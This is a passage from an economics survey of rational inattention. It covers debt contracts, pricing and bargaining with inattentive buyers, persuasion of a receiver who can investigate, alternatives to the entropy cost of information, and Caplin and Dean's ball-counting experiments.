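One of the two assumptions behind Yang's result is that no state is harder to learn about than another. If the buyer can instead see θ for free whenever it is above some level, the buyer accepts in those states exactly when the payment covers the price, so the seller pays exactly q there. Debt is still the best shape below that level, but the contract as a whole is no longer a debt. *Optimality of Debt under Flexible Information Acquisition* (Yang, 2020) identifies conditions on more general information costs that preserve the result.

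The other assumption is that the asset exists whether or not the sale goes through. The buyer's investigation then creates no value and only moves money from the seller to the buyer, at a cost. When an entrepreneur needs money to start a project, by contrast, the investor's refusal stops the project, which is valuable if the project is bad.

Suppose a project costs 0.5 and returns 0 or 1 with equal odds, so funding it without investigation only breaks even on average. An investor with λ = 0.5 who kept the whole return would investigate, fund 73 per cent of good projects and 27 per cent of bad ones, and expect a profit of 0.060 after the cost of information. The entrepreneur therefore has a reason to offer the investor a payment that rises with the return, so that the investor will want to tell good projects from bad.

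Yang and Zeng (2019), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Production*, work out which security does this best. If the entrepreneur has enough bargaining power, debt is optimal when information is not very valuable for production, and a combination of debt and equity is optimal when information is very valuable. Equity alone is optimal if the investor has strong bargaining power or can acquire information only after providing the money. This could help explain why both kinds of contract exist. Yang suggested in 2011 that equity suits risky start-ups, whose projects need screening, while debt suits mature firms that mainly want to raise cash.

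### Pricing to buyers who may not notice

Yang's buyer sees the offer and investigates only the asset. In many markets, such as those for mortgages and insurance, the offer itself takes effort to understand. *Simple Market Equilibria with Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (Matejka and McKay, 2012) studies firms selling to consumers who need effort to learn the terms.

The logit formula determines how much such a firm will charge. Suppose firm i has no production costs and sets a price x. The buyer has already chosen what to pay attention to, so a change in x does not alter the weights. It changes only the payoff from buying, and the probability P_i of a sale falls at the rate P_i(1 − P_i)/λ. Profit xP_i is therefore highest at

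x = λ / (1 − P_i).

If N identical firms share the market and the buyer always buys from one of them, P_i is 1/N and the price is λN/(N − 1). With λ at 0.5, this is 1.00 for two firms, 0.75 for three and 0.56 for ten. The price always stays above λ, even though the products are identical and production is free. Matejka and McKay find that the price rises with the cost of information and falls with the number of firms, and that a firm charges more when buyers have favourable prior information about it. They also find that a new entrant can increase demand for the existing firms.

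The logit formula is difficult to apply here because mutual information depends only on what the buyer expects, so noticing an event with prior probability zero adds nothing to it. A buyer who is certain that the price will be 1 could plan to spot and reject any other price without increasing mutual information. *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2020) shows that such threats support many equilibria when a single seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Ravid excludes them by requiring the buyer's plan to remain optimal if the seller makes very rare mistakes. The logit formula then applies to every price, including those the seller is never expected to charge. Matejka and McKay avoid the problem by restricting the attention strategies available to the buyer.

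### Bargaining with one seller

In Ravid's game, the seller knows the quality v of the good, and the buyer incurs an attention cost to learn about both the quality and the price. The seller again charges λ/(1 − P), where P is the probability of acceptance at that quality. If the buyer always accepted, the seller would always want to raise the price. The buyer must therefore sometimes refuse, even though both sides could always gain from trading.

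The simplest case is a good of known quality 1, with λ at 0.5. The price must equal 1, because the buyer would always accept if it were lower and never accept if it were higher. The seller is willing to charge this price only if P, the probability that the buyer accepts, is one half, so half of all possible sales fail.

If the quality is 1 or 2 with equal odds, the equilibrium is as follows.

| Quality | Price | Probability of acceptance |
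|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.163 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 1.819 | 0.725 |

The buyer overpays for the low-quality good and underpays for the high-quality one, and Ravid proves that this holds in general. After the cost of information, the buyer's expected gain is small, at 0.012. If the buyer knew the quality beforehand, the seller would charge what the good was worth and this gain would disappear.

Trade breaks down completely when the attention cost λ is too high. As P approaches zero, the price approaches λ, so by Yang's condition the buyer always refuses without investigating if the average of e^(v/λ − 1) is at most 1. In the example, this happens once λ reaches about 1.58. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* reaches the related conclusion that responders who observe offers imperfectly must refuse with positive probability, and that more noise makes refusal more likely.

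A second seller can remove the inefficiency. *Competing to Commit* (Cusumano, Fabbri and Pieroth, 2023) compares two sellers who compete with two who set prices together and so behave like Ravid's single seller. Competing sellers have a reason to undercut each other, and the buyer can restrain them by responding to the difference between their prices, without refusing to buy. The table continues the example with qualities 1 and 2.

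| λ | Competing: price and joint revenue (the buyer always buys) | Colluding: chance of a sale | Colluding: revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

When attention takes a lot of effort, the sellers earn more by competing than by colluding. Colluding sellers would like to promise a moderate price, but an inattentive buyer knows they would break the promise.

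*Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2015) lets a single seller make another offer after a refusal. The buyer is less likely to accept bad offers than good ones, so each refusal makes low quality seem more likely, and a seller of a good product has to lower the price. When offers are frequent and λ approaches zero, the buyer's expected gain approaches half the difference between the average quality and the lowest, which is 0.25 in the example. With only one offer, the seller would get everything in the same limit.

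Sellers may also exploit inattention to quality alone. In the pricing game of Martin (2017), sellers of high-quality goods charge a high price, and sellers of low-quality goods sometimes do the same. Prices are generally more informative when buyers can learn about quality more easily, but this does not always benefit the buyer. *Attention Holdup* (Fabbri, 2025) studies a producer who chooses the product's quality and, in equilibrium, randomises between zero quality and a quality worth more than the price. As learning about quality becomes easier, the high quality rises, but the buyer has to trade less often to deter the producer from deviating.

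### Persuading someone who can investigate

A sender who cannot change the payoffs may still influence a decision by supplying information. Choosing what information to supply is closely related to choosing the payoffs. Mensch (2019), in *Screening Inattentive Buyers*, shows that designing a sales mechanism for buyers who choose what to learn reduces to a problem of Bayesian persuasion.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor's plan produces posteriors of 0 and 0.5 and depends on the judge having no other source of information. At a posterior of 0.5, a judge who could investigate at 0.5 per nat would keep investigating until the probability of guilt was either 0.119 or 0.881, rather than convict immediately.

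*Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková 2018, later joint work with Alfonso Montes) analyses this case under an entropy cost. The sender's problem is ordinary persuasion restricted to posteriors at which the receiver would choose to learn nothing more. This restriction does not hurt the sender. If some message would lead the receiver to investigate and reach one of two posteriors, the sender can produce those posteriors directly. The receiver then takes the same actions as often as before and has no reason to investigate further.

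For the judge, these are the beliefs below 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)) and above e^(1/λ)/(1 + e^(1/λ)). The prosecutor does best by inducing posteriors of 0 and the upper cutoff.

| Judge's λ | Posterior on guilt when convicting | Defendants convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 31% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 34% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 41% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.622 | 48% | 82% |
| Cannot investigate | 0.5 | 60% | 70% |

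The judge never spends anything on information in any row. The mere ability to investigate forces the prosecutor to provide better evidence.

With more states, the conditions under which the decision maker learns nothing are linear in beliefs, so the permitted posteriors for each action form a region with flat sides. If the sender cares only about the action, the sender needs to consider only the corners of these regions, because any other point in a region is an average of corners that lead to the same action. Matysková likewise identifies a finite set of signals that satisfy the constraint.

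### Persuading someone who must pay to read

The judge in these examples reads the prosecutor's report without effort. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019), the receiver has no other source of information, and processing what the sender provides takes effort. *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Liao, 2020) draws this distinction and adopts the first setting to study how Fox News influenced American voters in 2000. It estimates that the channel gave voters very little information but still shifted the vote by a significant margin.

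When reading a message takes effort, the message replaces the state in the receiver's attention problem. The receiver's choice probabilities follow the logit formula, using each action's expected payoff given the message. The receiver's posteriors can only be averages of those that a full reading would produce, and the sender cannot choose the averages. The message must also be worth reading. The prosecutor's original plan fails at any λ above zero because a report that leaves the probability of guilt at 0.5 makes the judge no better off convicting than acquitting. The judge would therefore ignore the report and acquit everyone.

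When λ is 0.5, full disclosure is optimal for the prosecutor, and the judge, who reads the report imperfectly, convicts 24 per cent of defendants. When λ is 0.1, the optimal report would lead an attentive reader to put the probability of guilt at either 0 or about 0.64, and the judge convicts 43 per cent. Lowering λ, which makes information easier to acquire, therefore helps the prosecutor here. It hurts the prosecutor in Matysková's setting, where the judge could investigate independently and, with λ at 0.1, would convict only 30 per cent.

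Bloedel and Segal find that a sender whose interests conflict with the receiver's does best with detailed messages, which exploit inattention and induce mistakes, while a sender who agrees with the receiver about the best action does best with simple messages, which focus attention and reduce mistakes. UCLA's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* gives the example of an online retailer deciding which product details and reviews to display.

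Some conflict remains even when the sender and receiver agree about the best action, because only the receiver bears the effort of attention. Bloedel (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, treats this as moral hazard, the problem that arises when one person's effort benefits another who does not share the burden. The sender would like the receiver to read more carefully than the receiver wants to, and so is tempted to exaggerate. Bloedel and Segal find that, for this reason, even a sender with the receiver's preferences gains from being able to commit to a rule for what to report.

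## What depends on the entropy cost, and what other costs imply

The games, contracts and persuasion problems above mostly assume a cost of λ times mutual information. Engineers have a strong reason to measure information this way, but that reason applies less strongly to human attention. Some of the earlier results hold under almost any cost of information, while others, including the logit formula, depend on the entropy cost.

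### Counting questions

The main argument for entropy comes from coding. Suppose an employer must use yes-or-no questions to find out which of four applicants is suitable, and the prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best plan is to ask about the applicants in order, starting with the most likely. This takes one question half the time, two questions a quarter of the time and three otherwise, for an average of 1.75. The entropy of the prior is also 1.75 bits. In general, Shannon's coding theorem shows that the smallest average number of questions is at least the entropy in bits and less than the entropy plus one.

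In small problems, a gap of up to one question is large. If the first of two applicants is suitable with probability 0.9, the entropy is only 0.469 bits, but finding out still takes one question. Someone with many independent cases like this can do better by asking about several at once, for example whether the first applicant is suitable in both of two cases. The best plan needs an average of 0.645 questions per case for pairs and 0.533 for groups of three, and the average approaches 0.469 as the groups grow. With large groups, mutual information is therefore approximately the number of questions per case that a signal saves.

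Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, doubt that theorems from communications engineering justify using the entropy cost for attention. The theorems rely on spreading questions over many cases, which an employer with one post to fill cannot do. They also allow any yes-or-no question and count each one equally. Suppose a screen shows 100 red and blue balls, of which 40, 49, 51 or 60 are red. One could ask whether more than 50 are red, or whether the number is either 49 or 60. Each question rules out half the possibilities, but a person looking at the screen would find the second harder to answer.

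Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, distinguish the effort of reading a newspaper from the cost of producing it. Sims had the reader's effort in mind, and the number of bits in a story is a poor measure of what it cost to report.

### States with the same payoffs

*Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) uses the screen of balls to show what the entropy cost implies. The number of red balls takes one of four equally likely values. Accepting an offer pays 1 if most of the balls are blue and −1 if most are red, and refusing pays 0. With λ = 0.5, the logit formula gives a 0.881 probability of accepting whether 40 or 49 balls are red, although the blue majority is much harder to see with 49.

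Suppose the decision maker instead accepted with probability 0.95 at 40 red balls and 0.812 at 49, with matching accuracy when most of the balls were red. The expected payoff would be the same, but the mutual information would rise from 0.328 to 0.352 nats. The entropy of the exact number equals the entropy of the majority colour plus the average entropy of the number once the colour is known. Mutual information divides in the same way, into information about the colour and further information about the number given the colour. The second part adds to the cost without raising the payoff, so the best signal contains none of it.

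Under the entropy cost, if every action has the same payoff in two states, the decision maker behaves identically in both, and merging them changes nothing. Caplin and colleagues call this property *invariance under compression* and describe it as the behaviour of an ideal encoding machine, which wastes no resources on irrelevant distinctions. But because the cost depends on the probabilities of the states and not on what the states are, it can't account for similar-looking states being harder to tell apart. Yet in experiments where subjects have to identify the majority, they do better when it is larger.

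### What each result needs

Caplin and colleagues place entropy within a wider class. A cost is *posterior-separable* if it has the form

Σ_s P(s) T(γ_s) − T(μ),

where T is a strictly convex function that measures how much certainty a belief contains. Setting T equal to −λH gives the Shannon model. In general T may differ from one prior to another. If the same T applies at every prior, the cost is *uniformly* posterior-separable.

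| Result | What it requires of the cost |
|---|---|
| Raising an action's payoff in one state never lowers its probability in that state | The cost does not depend on payoffs |
| One signal per action; duplicates count as one option | More informative signals cost more |
| Concavification; no need for more actions than states | Posterior-separable |
| Posteriors stay the same when the prior changes | Uniformly posterior-separable |
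| Weighted logit formula; invariant likelihood ratios | Entropy |

The proof that the decision maker needs only one signal per action relied on merging two signals that led to the same choice. The merged signal is less informative, so the conclusion holds for any cost that rises with informativeness, as Pomatto and colleagues note. Merging also shows that adding a duplicate of an action cannot change what the decision maker achieves.

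Concavification also requires each posterior to contribute an amount that does not depend on which other posteriors the plan includes, because it treats the value of a plan as the average height of points on a curve. A cost that is a strictly convex function of mutual information violates this condition. If T varies with the prior, one can still draw the curve and find the highest chord, but the curve changes shape when the prior changes, and the best posteriors generally change too.

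The logit formula requires the slope of T to be logarithmic. Where a chord touches the curves of two actions, the difference in their payoffs equals a difference in the slope of T, so if that slope is logarithmic, solving for the posteriors gives exponentials. Caplin and colleagues prove that entropy is the only uniformly posterior-separable cost that is invariant under compression. Their published version (2022) splits the characterisation between two axioms. Locally Invariant Posteriors identifies the uniformly posterior-separable costs, Only Payoffs Matter identifies the costs that ignore irrelevant distinctions, and only entropy satisfies both.

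A cost can also have the invariance property without being posterior-separable. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* constructs such a cost by replacing relative entropy with a related measure, the Rényi divergence, to relax a rigid feature of the Shannon model. In that model, when one action's payoff in a state rises by λ, the ratio of that state's posterior probability under this action to its posterior probability under another chosen action is always multiplied by e, however large the initial payoff gap.

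### A cost with a different response to incentives

Caplin and Dean make this response adjustable with a single extra parameter, ρ. With two states, the marginal cost of raising the posterior γ is

T′(γ) = λ [γ^(1−ρ) − (1 − γ)^(1−ρ)] / (1 − ρ).

As ρ approaches 1, the marginal cost becomes λ ln[γ/(1 − γ)], which is the entropy case. A higher ρ makes it rise more steeply near certainty.

In the running example, let the right choice yield utility c instead of 1. The highest chord is again horizontal and touches each net utility curve at its peak. The decision maker is therefore right with probability γ after either recommendation, where T′(γ) = c. To isolate the response to incentives, the table uses a different λ (0.843, 0.5 and 0.138) for each ρ, so that accuracy at c = 1 is the same for every ρ.

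| Payoff from the right choice | Accuracy, ρ = 0.5 | Accuracy, ρ = 1 (entropy) | Accuracy, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.795 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 1.5 | 0.989 | 0.953 | 0.916 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.967 |

Raising the payoff from 1 to 2 cuts the error rate from 11.9 to 1.8 per cent under the entropy cost, but only to 6.4 per cent when ρ is 2. Caplin and Dean introduced this family of costs because their experimental subjects responded less to incentives than the entropy cost implies.

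When ρ is below 1, the marginal cost of certainty is finite and equals λ/(1 − ρ). Full information becomes optimal once the payoff reaches that level, which is 2λ for ρ = 0.5, or about 1.69 in the table. (Caplin and Dean's text puts this threshold at about 1.1 when λ is 1, but their formula implies 2.) Above the threshold, the decision maker acquires full information at every prior, even 0.99, which Denti finds counterintuitive. When ρ is 1 or more, the marginal cost has no upper limit and full information is never optimal.

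Any ρ other than 1 also violates invariance under compression. For given choice probabilities, each state's contribution to the cost is proportional to μ(ω)^(2−ρ). Suppose the employer's reference letter is equally likely to be on white or cream paper, and the paper has no bearing on who is suitable. Splitting state 1 into white and cream versions leaves its total contribution unchanged under entropy, but reduces it by 29 per cent when ρ is 0.5 and doubles it when ρ is 2. An analyst who uses a cost with ρ other than 1 must therefore decide which distinctions to include in the description of the problem.

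The family is a version of an alternative entropy that the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988. It can make unlikely states proportionally more costly to learn about than likely ones, but it treats all equally likely states alike, so it does not account for how similar states are.

### Making similar states harder to tell apart

Hébert and Woodford's cost lets the analyst specify which states are close to each other by grouping them into *neighbourhoods*. In a simple version, the states lie in a row and each adjacent pair is a neighbourhood. The cost is λ times the sum of the expected falls in entropy within the pairs, each weighted by the pair's probability. A signal that helps separate 49 red balls from 51 adds to the cost directly. Separating 40 from 60 adds to it only because the signal must also separate some of the adjacent pairs in between.

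In Walker-Jones's example, the log odds of choosing correctly under this cost are exactly twice as high at 40 or 60 red balls as at 49 or 51. A state in the middle has neighbours on both sides, so more accurate behaviour there requires separating it from more states.

Pomatto and colleagues start from the cost of producing evidence. Their main assumptions are that two independent tests together cost the sum of their separate costs, and that a test with only a 50 per cent chance of producing a result costs half as much as one that always does. Surveying 100 customers therefore costs ten times as much as surveying 10. With a technical continuity condition, these assumptions imply that the cost is

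Σ_{i,j} β_ij Σ_s P(s | i) ln [P(s | i) / P(s | j)],

where i and j are states. The inner sum is the average strength of the evidence for i over j when i is true, and β_ij is the price of that evidence. A doctor might assign a high β to two viral infections with similar symptoms and a low β to a viral and a bacterial one.

Under the entropy cost, each repeat of a test adds less cost than the one before. Suppose a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time or tails 80 per cent of the time, with even odds. One flip conveys 0.193 nats about the bias, and a second adds only 0.126. An unlimited number of flips conveys 0.693 nats, so it costs less than four times as much as one flip. A laboratory that paid for each flip would instead face the constant marginal cost of Pomatto and colleagues, and its total cost would grow without limit as it approached certainty.

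When states are numbers, such as heights or counts of balls, Pomatto and colleagues propose making β inversely proportional to the squared distance between the states. They derive this from two conditions: the difficulty of separating two values depends only on the distance between them, and a measurement with a given normally distributed error costs the same whatever values the analyst considers possible. The strength of evidence from such a measurement grows with the squared distance, which cancels the distance in β, so the cost of the measurement is proportional to its precision, as in many older models.

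The table compares the three costs in Walker-Jones's example. It uses λ = 0.5 for the entropy cost, λ = 1 for the neighbourhood cost, and β equal to 0.8 divided by the squared distance for Pomatto and colleagues' cost.

| Red balls | Probability of accepting: entropy | Neighbourhoods of adjacent pairs | Constant marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.881 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| 49 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.578 |
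| 51 | 0.119 | 0.175 | 0.422 |
| 60 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.050 |

Both alternatives make small majorities harder to see. Under the neighbourhood cost, behaviour still changes sharply between 49 and 51 because this version counts each step between neighbouring states equally, whether they differ by 2 balls or 9. With the squared-distance weights, behaviour at 49 and 51 is nearly the same. Pomatto and colleagues prove that a cost with such weights limits how much choice probabilities can differ between nearby states. This kind of continuity produces a unique equilibrium in coordination games.

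When the state is a continuous one-dimensional variable, Hébert and Woodford's cost becomes the average Fisher information, which measures how well a signal separates each value from those right next to it. Like mutual information, it leads to normally distributed signals when losses are squared and the prior is normal, but it rises linearly with the signal's precision rather than logarithmically. If the state has several dimensions and only one affects payoffs, the decision maker learns about that dimension alone under mutual information, while the best signal under Fisher information also draws on other dimensions that vary with it.

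Walker-Jones shows that ease of learning can bias estimates of people's preferences. An investor chooses between a local and a foreign business, each independently worth 1 or 0 with even odds. In the extreme case, the investor can learn about the local business at a cost of 0.5 per nat and cannot learn about the foreign one at all. The investor then chooses the local business with probability 0.731 if it is good and 0.269 if it is bad, and so usually picks the local business when both are good and the foreign one when both are bad. An analyst using an ordinary logit would conclude that a good local business is worth more than a good foreign one, and that a bad local business is worth less than a bad foreign one. Unconditional choice probabilities can reveal this error in the Shannon model, but they would not here, because the investor picks each business half the time overall.

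Walker-Jones's own cost function is built from the costs of simple questions, which can differ depending on what the question is about. Under this cost function, raising an option's payoff can make people less likely to choose it.

### Learning a little at a time

In the models so far, the decision maker chooses an information structure all at once, but real investigations often continue until the evidence seems strong enough. Abraham Wald analysed this stopping problem in 1945, and Morris and Strack (2019) show in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information* that it leads to posterior-separable costs.

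Their model has two states, and the decision maker watches a noisy signal that drifts upwards in one and downwards in the other. Watching has a cost per unit of time, c(γ), which may depend on the current belief γ. In the running example, the best plan is to keep watching until the belief in state 1 reaches 0.881 or 0.119. Starting from 0.6, the belief reaches the upper limit first with probability 0.631, because beliefs must average to the prior. The prior affects how likely the belief is to reach each limit first but not where the limits are, which gives an intuitive reason for locally invariant posteriors.

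To find the equivalent cost function T, consider a brief moment of watching. If the noise has variance σ² per unit of time, the belief moves with variance 4γ²(1 − γ)²/σ². The expected value of a convex function T then rises at half its second derivative times this variance. Setting the rise equal to the cost of watching gives

T″(γ) = σ² c(γ) / [2γ²(1 − γ)²].

All stopping rules that produce the same posteriors therefore have the same expected cost, which is posterior-separable. Conversely, any sufficiently smooth T corresponds to some cost of watching.

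For entropy, the cost of watching has to be proportional to γ(1 − γ). Someone who is 99 per cent sure would then pay only 4 per cent as much per minute as someone at even odds. Morris and Strack think this might describe mental effort in some situations but find it less natural for physical investigation, where a test costs the same whoever orders it. A constant cost per minute gives a different function,

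T(γ) = k (2γ − 1) ln [γ/(1 − γ)],

where k depends on the cost and the noise. If k is such that the decision maker is right 88.1 per cent of the time when the payoff is 1, doubling the payoff reduces the error rate to 5.6 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent under entropy. At any one prior, this is a special case of the cost of Pomatto and colleagues.

With more than two states, watching a single fixed signal cannot produce every combination of posteriors that averages to the prior. Hébert and Woodford, in *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, instead let the decision maker choose what to look at from moment to moment. They find that, in a broad class of cases, the resulting choice frequencies match those of a static rational inattention problem. Both entropy and their neighbourhood costs can arise in this way. Gradual learning therefore supports using uniformly posterior-separable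 costs, without favouring entropy among them.

### Matching any random utility model

Researchers can reproduce a wide range of choice data if they are free to change the cost. Fosgerau, Melo, de Palma and Shum proved this for *additive random utility models*, which add a random disturbance with a fixed distribution to each option's payoff. At a given prior, the choice probabilities of any such model match those of a rational inattention model with some generalised entropy cost, and vice versa.

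The proof generalizes the convex conjugacy between entropy and the logit. In a random utility model, the choice probabilities are the derivatives of the best option's expected value with respect to the options' payoffs. With extreme-value disturbances, the convex conjugate of this expected value is Σ_i q_i ln q_i. A different distribution of disturbances gives a different conjugate, which replaces Σ_i q_i ln q_i in the information cost. In each state, the decision maker then chooses as the random utility model predicts, with a constant added to each option's payoff.

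The *nested logit*, in which similar options form groups, is an example. Its cost is λ per nat for information about which group to choose from, and only a fraction of λ per nat for information about which member to choose. A traveller with this cost responds more strongly to differences between two buses than to differences between a bus and the train. But this is no longer a cost of information alone, because it depends on which options a signal recommends as well as on what the signal reveals about the state.

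The equivalence holds only at a given prior because the added constants depend on the unconditional choice probabilities, which change with the prior. In the running example, the constant for f exceeds the constant for g by 0.269 at a prior of 0.6 but by 1.066 at a prior of 0.8, so no random utility model with fixed constants matches the choices at both. Data from a single prior are therefore not enough to tell whether random choices come from varying tastes or from costly information.

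### Recovering the cost from behaviour

Caplin and colleagues show how an observer could measure the cost of information without assuming a formula for it. The observer finds a problem in which the decision maker is indifferent between learning and not learning, and the cost is the difference in expected payoff between the two plans. Suppose the odds are even and the employer can hire f, g or the safe applicant h. If the employer is indifferent between investigating and hiring h when h is worth 0.717, and investigating leads to the correct choice 88.1 per cent of the time, then investigating must cost 0.881 − 0.717 = 0.164. The Shannon model gives the same cost, 0.5 times the mutual information of 0.328 nats.

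This method works only if the decision maker's behaviour is consistent with some information cost. Each action must be optimal at the posterior where the decision maker takes it. Exchanging information structures among problems with the same prior must not raise total payoffs, since the exchange leaves the total cost unchanged. Further axioms narrow the cost first to the posterior-separable case, then to the uniformly posterior-separable case, and finally to entropy.

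Denti gives conditions on observable choices that directly test posterior separability. Applying them to experimental data, Denti finds the assumption compelling in some situations but not in others, and proposes a more general cost for some of the latter. *Modeling information acquisition* also uses a more general class of costs, called f-information, which includes every posterior-separable cost. The paper leaves open which patterns of choice would identify this class.

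Another set of axioms concerns how a decision maker ranks lists of actions before learning anything, knowing that they can investigate later. Henrique de Oliveira proposed the two main axioms in 2014, and *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (de Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) builds on them. One, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, implies that if an employer gains nothing from adding applicant h or applicant k to a list separately, then they gain nothing from adding both. The other, Ignorance Equivalence, requires every list to have a single action that the decision maker values exactly as much as the list, and that adds nothing when included in it. In the running example, this action is the fictitious applicant worth 0.808 in state 1 and 0.605 in state 2.

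Sims's original fixed capacity constraint violates Ignorance Equivalence. With a ceiling of 0.308 nats, the employer's expected payoff from f and g is 0.881. Suppose an action with an average payoff of 0.881 is added. The employer could take it half the time without learning anything and use all the capacity in the other half, when 0.615 nats would raise accuracy to about 99 per cent. Adding the action would therefore raise the expected payoff to about 0.935.

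De Oliveira and Mensch prove that the two axioms hold exactly when the cost is posterior-separable and satisfies a mild smoothness condition. Geometrically, the condition means that for every list, only one flat sheet rests on the concavified surface at the prior. All the commonly used costs satisfy this condition, including entropy, the neighbourhood costs and the cost of Pomatto and colleagues. If the cost function is also the same at every prior, the axioms imply that the cost is uniformly posterior-separable with a differentiable T.

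### When the options themselves are unclear

All these costs assume that the decision maker knows each action's payoff in each state. But someone buying health insurance may be unsure about both their future health and what each plan covers. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) shows that mutual information does not separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

Suppose two plans are behind doors A and B, in random order. One is better for a healthy buyer and the other for a sick buyer, and the buyer is equally likely to be healthy or sick. A perfect adviser says which door to open. The recommendation conveys one bit, although the adviser must know both the buyer's health and which plan is behind which door. If the buyer's health is already known, the adviser needs to learn only which plan is behind which door, but the recommendation still conveys one bit. Engh's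 cost is λ ln 2 in the first case and ηλ ln 2 in the second, where η, a number between 0 and 1, measures the cost of identifying the options relative to that of learning the state.

The weight on a type of option x in the logit formula becomes φ(x)^η P(x)^(1−η), as it does with a penalty for departing from a fixed default. Here the default φ(x) is the type's *exposure*, the share of available options that are of type x. Setting η to 0 gives the Shannon model.

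If η is above 0, the decision maker sometimes picks each type of option that has positive exposure, even one that is worse in every state. For example, suppose nine in ten plans on a website are worth 0 to everyone and the rest are worth 1. With λ at 0.5, the buyer picks a bad plan 55 per cent of the time if η is 1 and 14 per cent of the time if η is 0.5. The buyer picks bad plans by mistake, because avoiding all of them would require too much information. In the Shannon model, a buyer who knew what the plans covered would never pick a bad one.

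The website can therefore help buyers by showing a type of plan more often if they choose it more often than they encounter it, and less often if they choose it less often than they encounter it. Buyers can then make the same choices with less effort, and the site does not have to estimate anyone's preferences. Engh also shows how to estimate η when a new product arrives and leaves the relative exposure of two existing products unchanged. In each state, the log odds between the existing products should change by 1 − η times the change in their unconditional log odds. In the Shannon model, the two changes would be equal.

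## Laboratory tests and estimates from field data

The entropy cost and other cost functions predict different choices when payoffs, priors or states change, so economists can test them by changing one of these at a time. Most tests take place in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and the prior and knows the true state. Outside the laboratory, an analyst usually sees only people's choices and has to estimate their tastes and their cost of information together.

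### The data that the tests need

Ordinary choice data record how often people take each action, but a test of costly attention requires the conditional choice probability P_i(ω), the probability of taking action i in state ω. An experimenter can estimate these probabilities by giving a subject the same problem many times while the state varies at random.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for each action. If the two states are equally likely and a subject takes f in 80 per cent of rounds in state 1 and 30 per cent in state 2, the probability of state 1 when the subject takes f is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. The experimenter does not observe the subject's beliefs, but this *revealed posterior* is enough for the tests.

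Caplin and Dean developed a test that assumes no formula for the cost of information. Choices are consistent with some such cost if and only if they meet two conditions. One of these, No Improving Action Switches, requires each action to be the best one at its revealed posterior. In the example, a subject paid for matching the state meets this condition, since action f is right 73 per cent of the time when the subject takes it.

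The other condition, No Improving Attention Cycles, concerns what people learn in different problems. Suppose a subject is right 80 per cent of the time for a reward of 5 and 70 per cent of the time for a reward of 95. The expected payoffs add up to 4 + 66.5 = 70.5. Swapping the two levels of attention would raise the total to 3.5 + 76 = 79.5 without changing the total cost of information, so no cost function can explain the subject's choices. When only the reward for a correct answer changes, the condition requires that accuracy not fall as the reward rises.

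### Counting red and blue balls

In the standard task, the subject sees a screen with 100 balls, some red and some blue. The number of red balls is the state. The subject knows how likely each possible number is, can look for as long as they like, and then picks an action whose payoff depends on the number. Anyone willing to count would always be right, so mistakes show that attention has a cost.

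Caplin and Dean (2013) used this task to test how accuracy responds to rewards. The two states were equally likely, and a correct choice paid $2, $10, $20 or $30. In the easy version, 41 subjects had to judge whether there were 47 or 53 red balls. In the hard version, 46 subjects had to judge whether there were 49 or 51. Each subject faced each reward 50 times, and one randomly chosen round counted for payment.

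Accuracy was higher in the easy version and rose with the reward in both versions. Under the Shannon model's entropy cost, the reward divided by the difference in log posteriors should equal λ at every reward. Instead this ratio rose with the reward, which means that subjects increased their attention by less than the model predicts. The ratio differed significantly between every pair of the four rewards in the easy version, and between every pair except $20 and $30 in the hard version.

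Caplin and Dean then fitted two models to the average choices. The Shannon model fit best at λ = 8.7 in the easy version and 22.2 in the hard one, with a mean squared error of 0.020. The second model used their family of costs with the extra parameter ρ, which is 1 for entropy. A higher ρ makes people less responsive to rewards. With ρ at 7.01 in both versions, and costs of 0.002 and 0.046, the mean squared error fell to 0.002. A typical prediction was therefore off by about 14 percentage points under the Shannon model and 4 or 5 under the second model. Each fitted model implies the following accuracy.

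| Reward | Easy: entropy | Easy: ρ = 7.01 | Hard: entropy | Hard: ρ = 7.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 56% | 76% | 52% | 61% |
| $10 | 76% | 82% | 61% | 70% |
| $20 | 91% | 84% | 71% | 73% |
| $30 | 97% | 85% | 79% | 75% |

If the entropy cost matched attention at $2, it would predict far too much at $30, so its best fit predicts too little at $2. With ρ near 7, the error rate is roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of the reward, so a reward ten times as large removes only about a third of the mistakes. The extra parameter was bound to improve the fit, but the improvement was large enough that the model still scored better on the Akaike criterion, a standard measure that penalises a model for each parameter it adds.

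Risk aversion could explain part of the result. To a risk-averse subject, $30 is worth less than fifteen times as much as $2, so the incentive to be attentive grows more slowly than the dollar amounts. Caplin and Dean measured each subject's risk aversion with a series of choices between lotteries and repeated the test for the 50 subjects whose data allowed a precise estimate. When they treated dollars as payoffs, 17 of the 50 had a significantly higher estimated λ at $30 than at $2. After they corrected for risk aversion, 13 still did, and 2 had a significantly lower one. The test used a 10 per cent threshold, so chance alone would produce a few cases in each direction, but not 13 against 2. But for most of these subjects, 50 rounds per reward were too few to reject the entropy cost in either direction.

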